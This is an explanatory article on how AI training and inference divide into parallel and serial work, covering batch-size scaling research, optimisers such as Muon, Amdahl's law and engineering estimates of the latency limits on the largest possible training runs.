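# Parallel compute and serial time in AI progress, and what would change if large training runs could not be parallelised

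## How training and running AI models divide into parallel and serial work

Parallel compute and serial time are two inputs to AI development. Parallel compute is calculation that many chips carry out at the same time. A serial step is a computation that cannot begin until an earlier one has finished, and serial time is the calendar time that a chain of such steps takes, however many chips are available. Whether a company's AI models improve faster when it buys more chips depends on how much of the work it can spread across them.

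Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A model is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by large tables of numbers called matrices. Those numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and the largest models have more than a trillion. A training run sets the weights through repeated small updates. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. Developers do both mainly on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform many multiplications at once.

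### One update of the weights

A training run begins with weights that produce nonsense and corrects them a little at a time. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online handbook on training with many GPUs, breaks each round of correction into three steps. In the forward pass, text passes through the layers from first to last, and the model predicts each next token. The training software then measures the error in these predictions against the real text. In the backward pass, the software works from the last layer back to the first and calculates, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. These numbers make up the gradient. Finally, the software moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error. The next round repeats these steps on new text with the updated weights.

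The batch size is the amount of data the model processes before each update. The handbook puts it at 4 to 60 million tokens for recent language models.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a simple count of what all this costs. The forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token and the backward pass about twice as many, which makes six in all. The compute for a whole run is then roughly

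compute ≈ 6 × parameters × batch size × number of updates

A training run with large batches and few updates can use as much compute as one with small batches and many updates, but need far fewer serial steps.

Two chains of computation have to run in order during training. The first goes from layer to layer, because each layer needs the output of the one before it; in the backward pass, the order is reversed. The second goes from update to update, because the gradient for each batch depends on the weights produced by the previous update. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 61 layers, on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That required at least about 350,000 updates. Each update passes through 61 layers forwards and 61 backwards, so the run contained about 43 million layer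 computations that had to happen one after another.

The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the South Korean company SK Telecom trained a 61-layer model on roughly 10 trillion tokens in about 73 days. That works out at some 130,000 sequential updates, one about every 50 seconds. Extra chips can shorten a run by making each update quicker or by allowing larger batches, so that fewer updates are needed. Several days in, SK Telecom increased its GPUs by half, from 1,024 to 1,536, but raised the batch size by only an eighth. If the chips stayed equally efficient, each update took about a quarter less time, so most of the benefit must have come from quicker updates and only a small part from needing fewer of them.

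### Splitting one update over many chips

Chips can do much of the work in a single training update at the same time. The examples in a batch do not depend on one another, so different chips can compute the gradients for different examples and then average the results. During training, the model can predict every next token in an example in one pass, because the whole text is already available. Matrix multiplication can also be split up, since each entry in the result is a separate sum.

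*Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes several ways developers split training across chips. Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, different examples from the batch and combines their gradients before the update. Tensor parallelism divides the matrices, so that several chips each do part of one multiplication and then exchange results. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and each chip passes its output to the next, as on an assembly line. Some models also contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Developers can place different experts on different chips.

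Pipeline parallelism does not shorten the chain of layers that each example must pass through. It keeps the chips busy by splitting the batch into small portions, so that the first chip can start on the second portion while the second chip handles the first. Without this split, only one chip would work at a time. Tensor parallelism does make each layer faster, but the chips must exchange results after every one or two multiplications, and the next multiplication cannot start until they have done so. With data parallelism, such waiting is easier to avoid. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through the order of operations and finds that chips can combine one layer's gradients while still computing another's, so this exchange need not delay training unless the network is too slow for the total volume of data.

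Developers combine these methods, which multiplies the number of GPUs they can use. According to Epoch AI, the Falcon-180B training run split the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. SK Telecom used 16 pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism, because its GPUs had enough memory without it.

Training is already parallel on a huge scale. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on around 16,000 GPUs for around two months. One GPU working at the same efficiency would have needed about 2,700 years. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes large training runs as using hundreds of thousands of GPUs continuously for several months. How much further this can go is uncertain. Data parallelism needs a batch large enough to divide among the GPUs, and beyond the critical batch size, adding data to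 each update only slightly reduces the number of updates needed and wastes a lot of compute.

### Running a trained model

Inference is serial in a way that training is not, because the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each forward pass produces one token, and the next pass needs that token as input, so the model cannot predict the tenth token before it has produced the ninth. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore takes about 10,000 forward passes in order, and each pass must itself run through the model's layers in order.

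Copies of a trained model, meaning separate running instances of it, do not depend on one another in this way, so a developer with enough compute can run many at once on separate problems. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper on solving the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 test with freely available models, gives an example. On a server with four modest GPUs, each attempt at a puzzle advanced at 9 to 11 tokens a second, so an attempt of 96,000 tokens took close to three hours. In its faster configurations, the server produced several hundred tokens a second in total because it worked on many attempts at once. A second server of the same kind would double the number of attempts, but each would take just as long.

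Engineers can shorten the chain of serial steps somewhat. In speculative decoding, a helper that uses little compute guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those that match what it would have produced. The puzzle-solving server used four guessed tokens at a time. The speedup is useful but only a small multiple, and the model still has to finish checking one group before it can start on the next.

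Some recent training uses reinforcement learning, which combines two serial processes, generating tokens and updating weights. The model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the scores determine the next update of the weights. Many complete attempts, called rollouts, can run in parallel, but each is generated one token at a time. SK Telecom trained the last stage of A.X K1 with an on-policy method, in which the rollouts come from the model's current weights. The rollouts must finish before the update, and the update must finish before the next rollouts start, so one very long rollout can hold up the rest.

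For some problems, such as checking a thousand documents, many copies of a model can replace one copy that thinks for longer. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) argue that other problems are serial by nature, meaning that their steps depend on one another in a way that no efficient parallel method can remove. Their examples come from mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making.

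### Amdahl's law

Computer designers met the same difficulty long before there were language models. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, doubted that linking many processors together would pay off on real problems. Amdahl (1967) pointed out that about 40% of the instructions in working programs went on managing data, and that this overhead looked sequential. Even if engineers managed to halve it, he reckoned, it would hold a parallel machine to five to seven times the sequential rate. His paper contains no equations. The formula that now bears his name came out of the argument:

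speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel, measured by running time on one chip, and n is the number of chips. If a job takes 100 hours on one chip and 95% of the work is parallel, five hours are serial. With 100 chips, the other 95 hours shrink to 0.95, so the job takes 5.95 hours, a speed-up of about 16.8. With 1,000 chips, the speed-up is about 19.6. It can never exceed 20, because the five serial hours remain. The speed-up is very sensitive to the serial share. If 99% of the work is parallel, 100 chips give a speed-up of about 50, and the limit rises to 100.

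Amdahl's formula assumes that the job stays the same size as the machine grows. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people almost always run bigger problems on bigger computers. His group at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had run three engineering simulations on 1,024 processors and measured speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. The serial share of these programs was 0.4 to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200. The measured speed-ups were higher because the group made the simulations larger as the machine grew. Loading the program and similar serial tasks took no longer for a large simulation than for a small one, so almost all the added work was parallel. By this reckoning, a machine of 100 chips that spends 5% of its running time on serial work does about 95 times as much in that time as one chip would.

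A developer with ten times the chips can try to finish the same training run sooner, which is Amdahl's case, or train a larger model in the same time, which is Gustafson's. Training the larger model is usually easier. But Gustafson's calculation relies on the serial part staying the same size as the problem grows, which is doubtful for training.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best number of updates grows only as compute to the power 0.03. A hundred times more compute would then call for about 15% more updates, and nearly all the extra compute would go into a larger model and larger batches. That estimate has not held up. The Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, which Epoch AI uses as a rule of thumb, calls for about 20 tokens of data per parameter. A model with ten times the parameters therefore needs ten times the data, and also ten times the updates unless the batch grows. Larger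 models also tend to have more layers, which must be computed in order. The value of p in Amdahl's formula is therefore not the same for all AI training, but changes with the size of the model and how far the batch can grow.

### What extra compute can buy

AI developers can use extra chips to make one training run larger or faster, to run more experiments side by side, or to run more copies of a finished model.

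Research experiments are mostly smaller training runs that compare methods or datasets. Researchers can run a hundred at once if they know in advance which hundred they want. Often they do not, because the result of one experiment determines which is worth trying next. Research then has its own sequence of serial steps, in addition to those within each run. More copies of a finished model can serve more customers or, if the model is good enough, do more research. These copies can also be held up when one needs work that another has not yet finished.

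The three uses compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that laboratories whose stock of compute starts to grow more slowly could still increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share, but this would leave less for experiments.

Besides parallel compute and serial time, AI progress also depends on software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and methods that give the same capability for less compute. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that software progress improves efficiency by a factor of several each year, with very wide uncertainty. It also explains that these gains are usually combined with the growth in chips into a measure called effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from software progress.

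Suppose a developer trains one model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and its successor with 2 × 10²⁶, using new methods that need only a third as much compute to reach any given capability. Physical compute has doubled and efficiency has tripled, so the successor's effective compute is 6 × 10²⁶ operations. It should be about as capable as a model trained by the old methods with six times the original compute. This calculation assumes that the efficiency gain is the same for small and large runs. The essay describes this as a simplification, since some improvements help more at larger scale.

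The definition of effective compute does not include time. The successor's 2 × 10²⁶ operations could come from twice as many chips over the same period or from the same chips over twice the period, and its effective compute would be the same. Software gains also take time to arrive, because a better training method does not change the weights of a finished model. The developer has to complete a new run that uses the method, and the calendar time this takes is the retraining time.

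## Experiments on how far one training run can be spread over more chips

With data parallelism, using four times as many chips, each doing the same work per update, requires a batch four times as large. The run finishes sooner only if the larger batch reduces the number of updates needed. To measure this reduction, researchers train the same model at many batch sizes and count the updates each run needs to reach the same result. Developers can also shorten each update by dividing its work among more chips, until signal delays prevent further speedup, a limit called the latency wall.

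### Why larger batches stop helping

The ideal gradient for an update would be an average over every text the model might learn from. Nobody can compute that, so the training software estimates it by averaging over one batch. The estimate is noisy because each example's gradient also reflects that example's peculiarities, but averaging cancels some of this noise. If the examples are independent, the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size, so a batch 100 times larger has a typical error one tenth the size.

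With a very small batch, an update is mostly noise and has to be small. Two such updates in a row achieve about as much as one update that is twice as large and uses both batches, so doubling the batch halves the number of updates needed. With a very large batch, any two batches give nearly the same gradient, so doubling the batch mostly recomputes the same gradient.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, placed the crossover at the batch size where the noise is about as large as the gradient itself. They called it the gradient noise scale. Its simple form is

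noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here G is the ideal gradient, |G|² is its squared length, and tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, added up over all the weights. If that variance is 1,000 times the squared length of the gradient, the noise scale is 1,000 examples. They also worked out how much one well-chosen update lowers the loss, the number that measures the model's prediction error:

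progress per update = greatest possible progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

A batch one tenth the size of the noise scale gives 9% of the greatest possible progress. A batch equal to the noise scale gives 50%, and one ten times as large gives 91%.

The simple noise scale assumes that the loss has the same curvature in every direction, which McCandlish and colleagues call unrealistic. Their full version weights the noise by the curvature, but it takes more computation, so they mostly used the simple one.

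### The trade-off between updates and examples

Averaged over a whole run, this reasoning links the number of updates, or steps (S), to the number of examples processed (E) on the way to a given loss:

(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

Smin is the smallest number of updates that could reach that loss, which would require batches of unlimited size. Emin is the smallest number of examples that could reach it, which would require very small batches. No run can achieve both. The critical batch size is the ratio Bcrit = Emin/Smin.

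At a constant batch size B, the formula gives S and E separately. Write s for S/Smin, e for E/Emin and b for B/Bcrit. Then e = b × s, because E = B × S and Emin = Bcrit × Smin. Multiplying out the trade-off gives s × e = s + e. Replacing e with b × s and dividing by s leaves b × s = 1 + b, so s = 1 + 1/b and e = 1 + b. In the original symbols:

S = Smin × (1 + Bcrit/B)

E = Emin × (1 + B/Bcrit)

| Batch size | Updates | Examples |
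|---|---|---|
| ¼ Bcrit | 5 Smin | 1.25 Emin |
| Bcrit | 2 Smin | 2 Emin |
| 4 Bcrit | 1.25 Smin | 5 Emin |
| 16 Bcrit | 1.06 Smin | 17 Emin |

Suppose a developer training at a batch size of Bcrit quadruples its chips, which lets it process a batch of 4 Bcrit in the same time per update. The number of updates falls from 2 Smin to 1.25 Smin, so the run is 1.6 times as fast. The number of examples rises from 2 Emin to 5 Emin, so the run uses 2.5 times the compute. Adding even more chips could never make the run more than twice as fast as it was at Bcrit. Quadrupling the chips helps more if the developer starts at a quarter of Bcrit, where it makes the run 2.5 times as fast for 1.6 times the compute.

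The formula for updates can also be written as S = Smin + Emin/B. This has the form of Amdahl's law, with Smin as the serial part.

### Early measurements

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight kinds of task, including recognising handwritten digits, playing Atari games and playing the team computer game Dota 2. For most tasks they trained at a wide range of batch sizes, searched for the best learning rate (the size of each update) for each, and recorded the updates and examples needed to reach several levels of performance. The trade-off formula fitted most of the results well. Critical batch sizes ranged from about 20 images, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to at least 10 million observations, for five-against-five Dota. The Dota figure is only the batch size OpenAI's team was using, because a full set of test runs would have cost too much.

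The noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within roughly a factor of ten. The critical batch size typically grew tenfold or more during a run, because the gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise does not. In a test with an older type of language model, small and large networks had about the same noise scale at the same loss, so model size seemed to affect the noise scale only because larger models reach a lower loss.

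Kaplan and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text and fitted the critical batch size to the loss L alone:

Bcrit ≈ 2 × 10⁸ tokens / L^4.8

By this formula, the critical batch size roughly doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. For their largest models, it was 1 to 2 million tokens. Their estimate that the number of updates hardly grows with compute depended on this formula, because larger runs would reach a lower loss, which would allow larger batches, and nearly all the extra data could go into those batches instead of into more updates.

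### Data size, not model size

A larger model trained on the same data reaches a lower loss, so by Kaplan and colleagues' formula it should tolerate larger batches. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues tested this in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) by varying model size and data size separately. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on a public collection of web text and counted the updates needed to reach a target loss. They used a constant learning rate and a running average of the weights so that they could continue each run until it reached the target, instead of fixing its length in advance.

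In one comparison, models of different sizes were each trained to the loss they could reach with about 3 billion tokens. The critical batch size grew only as model size to the power 0.087, so a model ten times larger could use batches just 22% larger. In another, a 302-million-parameter model was trained on amounts of data ranging from about a quarter of the Chinchilla amount to four times that amount. The critical batch size grew as the amount of data to the power 0.47, so it roughly tripled with ten times the data. When model size and data grew together, the critical batch size rose about as fast as the growth in data alone would explain.

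Zhang and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason. As a network gets wider, its training behaviour approaches a limit, so beyond some width, widening it further barely changes the loss after each update, whatever the batch size. They define the critical batch size more strictly than McCandlish and colleagues did in 2018. Theirs is the batch size at which a run needs 20% more data than it would if larger batches required no extra data, whereas the 2018 definition uses the point where the data requirement doubles. By the trade-off formula, the stricter threshold is about a fifth as large, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

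Bergsma, Dey and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras reached the same conclusion with a different method in *Power Lines* (2025). They fitted a curve of loss against data for each batch size and used it to estimate how much data that batch size would need to reach a target loss. The trade-off formula fitted well except at very small batches. The critical batch size did not depend on model size, and it rose with data to a power of 0.46 in their smaller runs and about 0.5 across all runs. When they plotted it against loss instead, models of different sizes fell on separate lines. The earlier law relating critical batch size to loss holds within a single model size, because loss falls as data increases, but fails when model size and data vary independently.

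*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also fits a formula in which the relation between batch size and the number of updates changes with the amount of data but changes little with model size. Some researchers already plan experiments around the threshold of Zhang and colleagues. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) sets its batch sizes at least 20% below that threshold for runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens.

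Larger runs therefore take more serial time. If the batch size grows as data to the power 0.47, the number of updates must grow as data to the power 0.53. Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundred times more compute means ten times the data and a model ten times as large. The batch can then grow about threefold, and the number of updates rises about 3.4-fold, whereas Kaplan and colleagues expected a rise of 15%. A developer who spends all the extra compute on a larger model and keeps the data fixed can use hardly any more data parallelism.

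More data, by contrast, makes room for larger batches, so Bergsma and colleagues recommend training small models on a lot of data when speed matters. In their large-batch runs, a model with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter needed less compute and less time than one with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. Their measure of time assumes that an update takes twice as long on a model twice as large. If developers could spread all the work of an update over enough chips, large models trained on less data would finish sooner instead. Actual update times fall between these two cases, because developers can spread some of the work over more chips but the layers still have to run in order.

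### How the critical batch size changes during a run

McCandlish and colleagues saw the critical batch size grow during training, which a single figure for the whole run does not show. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured this growth directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, using OLMo, a family of language models whose weights and data the Allen Institute for AI has published. They took saved copies of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models from different points in training and continued each at several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses from smaller batches. It started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The two models followed similar curves.

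In the same test, the gradient noise scale was several orders of magnitude too small, and for the larger model it also followed a different trend. Merrill and colleagues point to its derivation, which assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in all directions. Developers train language models with Adam, which rescales the update for each weight. Kaplan and colleagues had found a rough match in their own models, so the noise scale may work in some settings, but it is not a safe substitute for test runs. The trade-off formula does not depend on the noise scale, because researchers can fit Bcrit directly to measured updates and examples.

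If the critical batch size starts small and grows, a developer can begin with small batches and enlarge them later. Merrill and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model this way on about 660 billion tokens, doubling the batch twice. The run needed 43% fewer updates than one that kept the small batch throughout, and its final loss was slightly lower, at 2.543 against 2.549. A run that used the largest batch from the start needed 75% fewer updates than the small-batch run, and its final loss was only slightly higher, at 2.551. On a set of question-answering tasks, the small-batch model made the best predictions and the model trained with the largest batch throughout made the worst. These differences were small and come from single runs, but they would not have been visible from training loss alone.

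The levelling-off is hard to reconcile with the finding that the critical batch size keeps rising with data. If 17 million tokens were a true ceiling, training on more data would eventually stop raising the critical batch size. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curve could produce the square-root growth that others measured. Their result also depends on an arbitrarily chosen tolerance of 0.01, and on continuations that used only a small fraction of the full run's data.

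### Very small batches

The optimal batch size is the one that gives the lowest loss from a fixed amount of data. In practice, going below it makes the loss worse, although the trade-off formula predicts that smaller batches always need fewer examples. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the optimal batch size from the critical batch size, which concerns how much extra data is needed to train in fewer steps.

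Bergsma and colleagues found that making batches too large raised the loss more than making them too small. They trained a 610-million-parameter model on a fixed amount of data and retuned one setting, the weight decay, for each batch size. The best loss was 2.563, with batches of 252 text sequences. The loss was 2.579 at a quarter of that batch size, 2.637 at 8 times, and 2.891 at 32 times.

Batch size can vary widely with little effect on the loss. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens reached almost the same best loss with batches of 256,000, 512,000 and 1 million tokens, and its best loss was about 0.004 higher with 2 million. Under the law of Zhang and colleagues, the 20% threshold for that much data is about 1.2 million tokens, so this set-up tolerated somewhat larger batches than the law predicts.

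*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) argues that plain gradient descent can work with small batches and that gradient accumulation is wasteful. Gradient accumulation means processing several portions of a batch one after another on the same chips and updating the weights only at the end. This imitates a large batch without spreading the work over more chips, so it loses the main benefit of large batches, which is shorter serial time. If batches had to stay small, training would therefore mainly be slower, and would waste little compute.

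### Optimisers that tolerate larger batches

All these limits depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into an update. AdamW, a variant of Adam, is the usual choice and adjusts each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each matrix of weights as a whole and evens out the update so that a few strong directions do not dominate it.

An optimiser helps a developer use more chips only if its advantage over other optimisers grows with batch size. One that needs half as many updates at every batch size makes training faster but does not allow more chips to be used. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) finds that Muon generally needs fewer updates than AdamW. It also warns against estimating a critical batch size from the point where the curve of updates against batch size bends. The bend is meaningful only if each doubling of the batch before it halved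 the number of updates.

Comparing how much data the two optimisers need at each batch size avoids this problem. In *Muon* (2025), a study of the optimiser on models with experts, the amount of data AdamW needs relative to Muon rises with the batch size. By contrast, *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) reports that, for a 320-million-parameter model, Muon's clear lead at small and moderate batch sizes narrowed at the largest ones.

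The largest of these tests favours Muon. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA on 3 trillion tokens, using AdamW with batches of 25 million tokens and Muon with batches of 25, 50 and 75 million. Tripling the batch size cuts the number of updates from about 120,000 to about 40,000. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, AdamW scored 73.4, and Muon scored 73.7, 74.8 and 74.0 in order of increasing batch size. On a harder version of the test, larger batches lowered Muon's score from 58.2 to 56.8 and then 55.6, but it remained above AdamW's 54.5.

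In training a 72-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, Muon with batches of 50 million tokens reached a lower loss than AdamW with batches of 25 million. The Muon-trained model did better on coding but worse on mathematics, where it averaged 80.8 against 84.0. Khona and colleagues also ran Muon and another matrix-based optimiser, SOAP, with batches of up to 100 million tokens, and report that both trained stably at batch sizes where AdamW got worse. They hypothesise that AdamW scales its updates incorrectly when large batches leave little noise in the gradient.

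Two features of these experiments make it hard to say how much of the benefit comes from Muon. First, the larger-batch runs began with small batches and increased them, while the 25-million-token runs did not, and Merrill and colleagues found that increasing the batch size during training helps even with Adam. Second, the two large models consist mostly of experts, each of which processes only a fraction of the batch. The 30-billion-parameter model sends each token to 6 of its 128 experts, so with a batch of 75 million tokens an average expert processes about 3.5 million. Models without experts may not tolerate batches as large.

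### From small models to frontier runs

Repeating a frontier run at ten batch sizes would cost too much, so developers have to extrapolate from smaller runs. The largest standard run of Zhang and colleagues used about 24 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion, nearly 1,400 times as many. Their law, extended to 33 trillion tokens, gives a critical batch size of about 52 million tokens at the 20% threshold. DeepSeek used batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, which is the same order of magnitude. The comparison is rough because the batch size a developer chooses can differ from the critical one. DeepSeek may have accepted some waste to finish sooner, and its model differs from Zhang and colleagues' small models in design as well as size.

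The same extrapolation gives a rough estimate of how much larger batches could speed up such a run. A 20% threshold of 52 million tokens corresponds to a Bcrit of about 260 million tokens. At that Bcrit, doubling DeepSeek's batch size would cut the number of updates by about 37% and use about 27% more compute. Even with unlimited batch sizes, the run would still need roughly a quarter of the updates. Using more chips to process larger batches could therefore shorten the run by a factor of about four at most, unless a better optimiser raises the limit.

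Across this gap, exponents of 0.46 and 0.53 give batch sizes that differ by a factor of only about 1.7. The difference would be larger if the critical batch size levelled off at 17 million tokens, as in the OLMo measurements, or if Muon really allowed batches three or four times as large.

Tests on small models can also miss failures that appear only at scale. Khona and colleagues found that a standard version of SOAP, run with large batches, made the loss of a 621-million-parameter model jump repeatedly before it settled. With 8 billion parameters, the same fault made training break down. They fixed it by using the current gradient to recalculate part of the optimiser at every update. A developer could also make the opposite mistake of underestimating the critical batch size, because a large batch performs worse than it should when the learning rate is badly chosen.

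The critical batch size also depends on how performance is measured. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) studies models that predict what users of a service will do next. It finds a critical batch size of about 570 for the loss, but only about a third of that for measures of how well the model ranks its top suggestions. If skills such as mathematics behave similarly in language models, a batch size that seems harmless to the loss could already be too large for those skills.

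Language models are now trained partly with reinforcement learning, but none of the recent experiments covers this. McCandlish and colleagues expected gradients to be noisier, and useful batches therefore larger, on long tasks with rare rewards. The millions of observations per batch in Dota are consistent with this. For language models, larger batches in reinforcement learning would mean running more rollouts in parallel.

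## Engineering estimates of the shortest possible large training run

Larger batches reduce the number of updates a training run needs, and more chips can make each update quicker. Both gains run out eventually, so every run has a minimum duration:

minimum duration = number of updates × minimum time per update

The shortest possible training time is the number of updates multiplied by the minimum time per update. Two million updates at three seconds each take 69 days. If no cluster can complete an update in under three seconds, a developer who buys ten times as many chips still waits 69 days. The number of updates depends on the amount of training data and the critical batch size. The minimum time per update depends on how finely developers can divide the work before the chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

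In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimated how large a run can get before it meets this limit. A direct test would take millions of GPUs, so they combined measurements of single GPUs with a mathematical model of a whole cluster. They measure a run's size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, and mostly assume it must finish in three months.

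### Why smaller pieces keep chips waiting

To multiply two square matrices with d rows each, a chip performs about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers, because it reads two matrices from memory and writes one back. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter, so a chip given a smaller piece of work spends a larger share of its time moving data. NVIDIA's H100 GPU can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and move 3.35 trillion bytes a second to or from its main memory. At those speeds, arithmetic and data movement take equal time when d is about 900, and with smaller matrices the arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

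The network between chips has the same problem. If a developer spreads a fixed model and batch over more chips, each chip does less arithmetic per update, but the data it must exchange shrinks more slowly or not at all. The GPUs in one server, typically eight, have fast links to each other. The links between servers are slower, so they usually become the bottleneck first.

Pipeline parallelism needs little communication but wastes time in another way, because the last chips have nothing to do until work reaches them. With P stages and a batch cut into m portions, the idle share is

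idle share = (P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

With 8 stages and 8 portions, chips are idle 47% of the time. With 32 portions, idle time falls to 18%, but each portion is a quarter of the size, and the chips have to read the weights from memory again for each one. A newer schedule removes the idle time by postponing calculations that no other stage depends on, but it still needs about twice as many portions as stages.

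Larger models have larger matrices, which give chips more work to do at the same time, but this work grows more slowly than the number of chips needed. To finish in the same three months, a run with 100 times the compute needs 100 times as many chips, but under the Chinchilla rule its model has only ten times the parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the batch size grows as compute to the power 1/6, or about 2.2-fold here, and that the number of layers grows about 1.9-fold. Each layer then has about 5.4 times as many weights. The work that chips can do at the same time depends on the weights per layer multiplied by the batch size, so it grows only about 12-fold. Dividing it among 100 times as many chips leaves each with a much smaller piece.

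### Where utilisation falls

Utilisation is the share of a chip's arithmetic capacity that does useful work. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that searches for the fastest way to split a training run over a cluster. They ran it for three generations of NVIDIA GPU and recorded the run size at which utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The limit fell between about 10²⁷ and 10²⁹ FLOP, and their best guess is 2 × 10²⁸. The newer H100 reached its limit at a smaller run size than the older A100, because its arithmetic speed had improved more than its memory and network.

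A run can go beyond this point at a higher cost. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation is typically proportional to the number of chips raised to the power −1/3 or −1/4. With an exponent of −1/4, 16 times as many chips run at half the utilisation and finish eight times as fast.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI expected runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in around three years if compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year. That is a 400-fold increase, which would take closer to four years at that rate; three years fits the paper's rounder figure of 10²⁸. Epoch AI later estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute grew at the same rate from there, runs would reach 2 × 10²⁸ around the start of 2028.

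The estimate is optimistic in assuming that GPUs never fail and in leaving out some of the data movement in real language models. But its assumption about batch size now looks too cautious. When Epoch AI replaced it with the law that Zhang and colleagues had just measured, the point at which utilisation falls moved from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Bergsma and colleagues later found that critical batch size grows with data in nearly the same way, so the higher figure is better supported. It would be too high if critical batch size levels off, as it did in the tests on OLMo. Under an even steeper law from an early DeepSeek paper, utilisation falls at 3 × 10³³ FLOP, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic.

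Better links between chips would also allow larger runs. NVIDIA sells a version of its H100 system that extends fast links across many servers. With it, each copy of the model can spread over enough chips for the weights to fit in the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units, and bandwidth is no longer the main limit. Runs can then grow to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP before signal delays reduce utilisation.

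To go much further, engineers would need both more bandwidth and shorter delays. In a simulation that gave every pair of GPUs the bandwidth of links inside a server and made all delays ten times shorter, utilisation stayed high for runs of up to about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say these assumptions may be unrealistically optimistic. According to Epoch AI, delays have improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of GPU performance since 2017. Cost may limit training runs first, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

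### The latency wall

A developer can make up for low bandwidth by buying more chips and links, but signal delays set a limit that more chips cannot remove. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed matrix multiplications on an A100 using NVIDIA's standard software and found that even tiny ones took at least 4.5 microseconds. Passing the result to other chips takes several microseconds more, so they allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication.

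Their simplified model has two multiplications per layer in the forward pass and counts the same number again in the backward pass. With 100 layers, an update takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. About 2.2 billion such updates fit into three months. With batches of 4 million tokens, they cover almost 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which is enough for a model of about 400 trillion parameters under the Chinchilla rule. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. In general,

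largest model = run time × batch size / (80 × layers × delay per multiplication)

The 80 is the product of 20 tokens per parameter and four multiplications per layer. Compute grows with the square of model size, so a tenfold reduction in delay raises the wall a hundredfold. An error in any of the four quantities is also squared, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph repeatedly warn that their figures are rough.

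They also give a limit of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP for runs that keep their chips busy. The absolute wall is nine times higher because it applies to a schedule that minimises delay and leaves most of the chips idle.

A separate Epoch AI study of what could stop AI scaling before 2030 uses different inputs. It allows nine months for training and assumes batches of 60 million tokens, a figure rumoured for OpenAI's GPT-4. It also assumes eight multiplications per layer instead of four, and that the number of layers grows as the cube root of model size. Each layer adds about 120 microseconds to an update if signals travel only within a server, and about 400 microseconds if they also pass through a tree of switches between servers.

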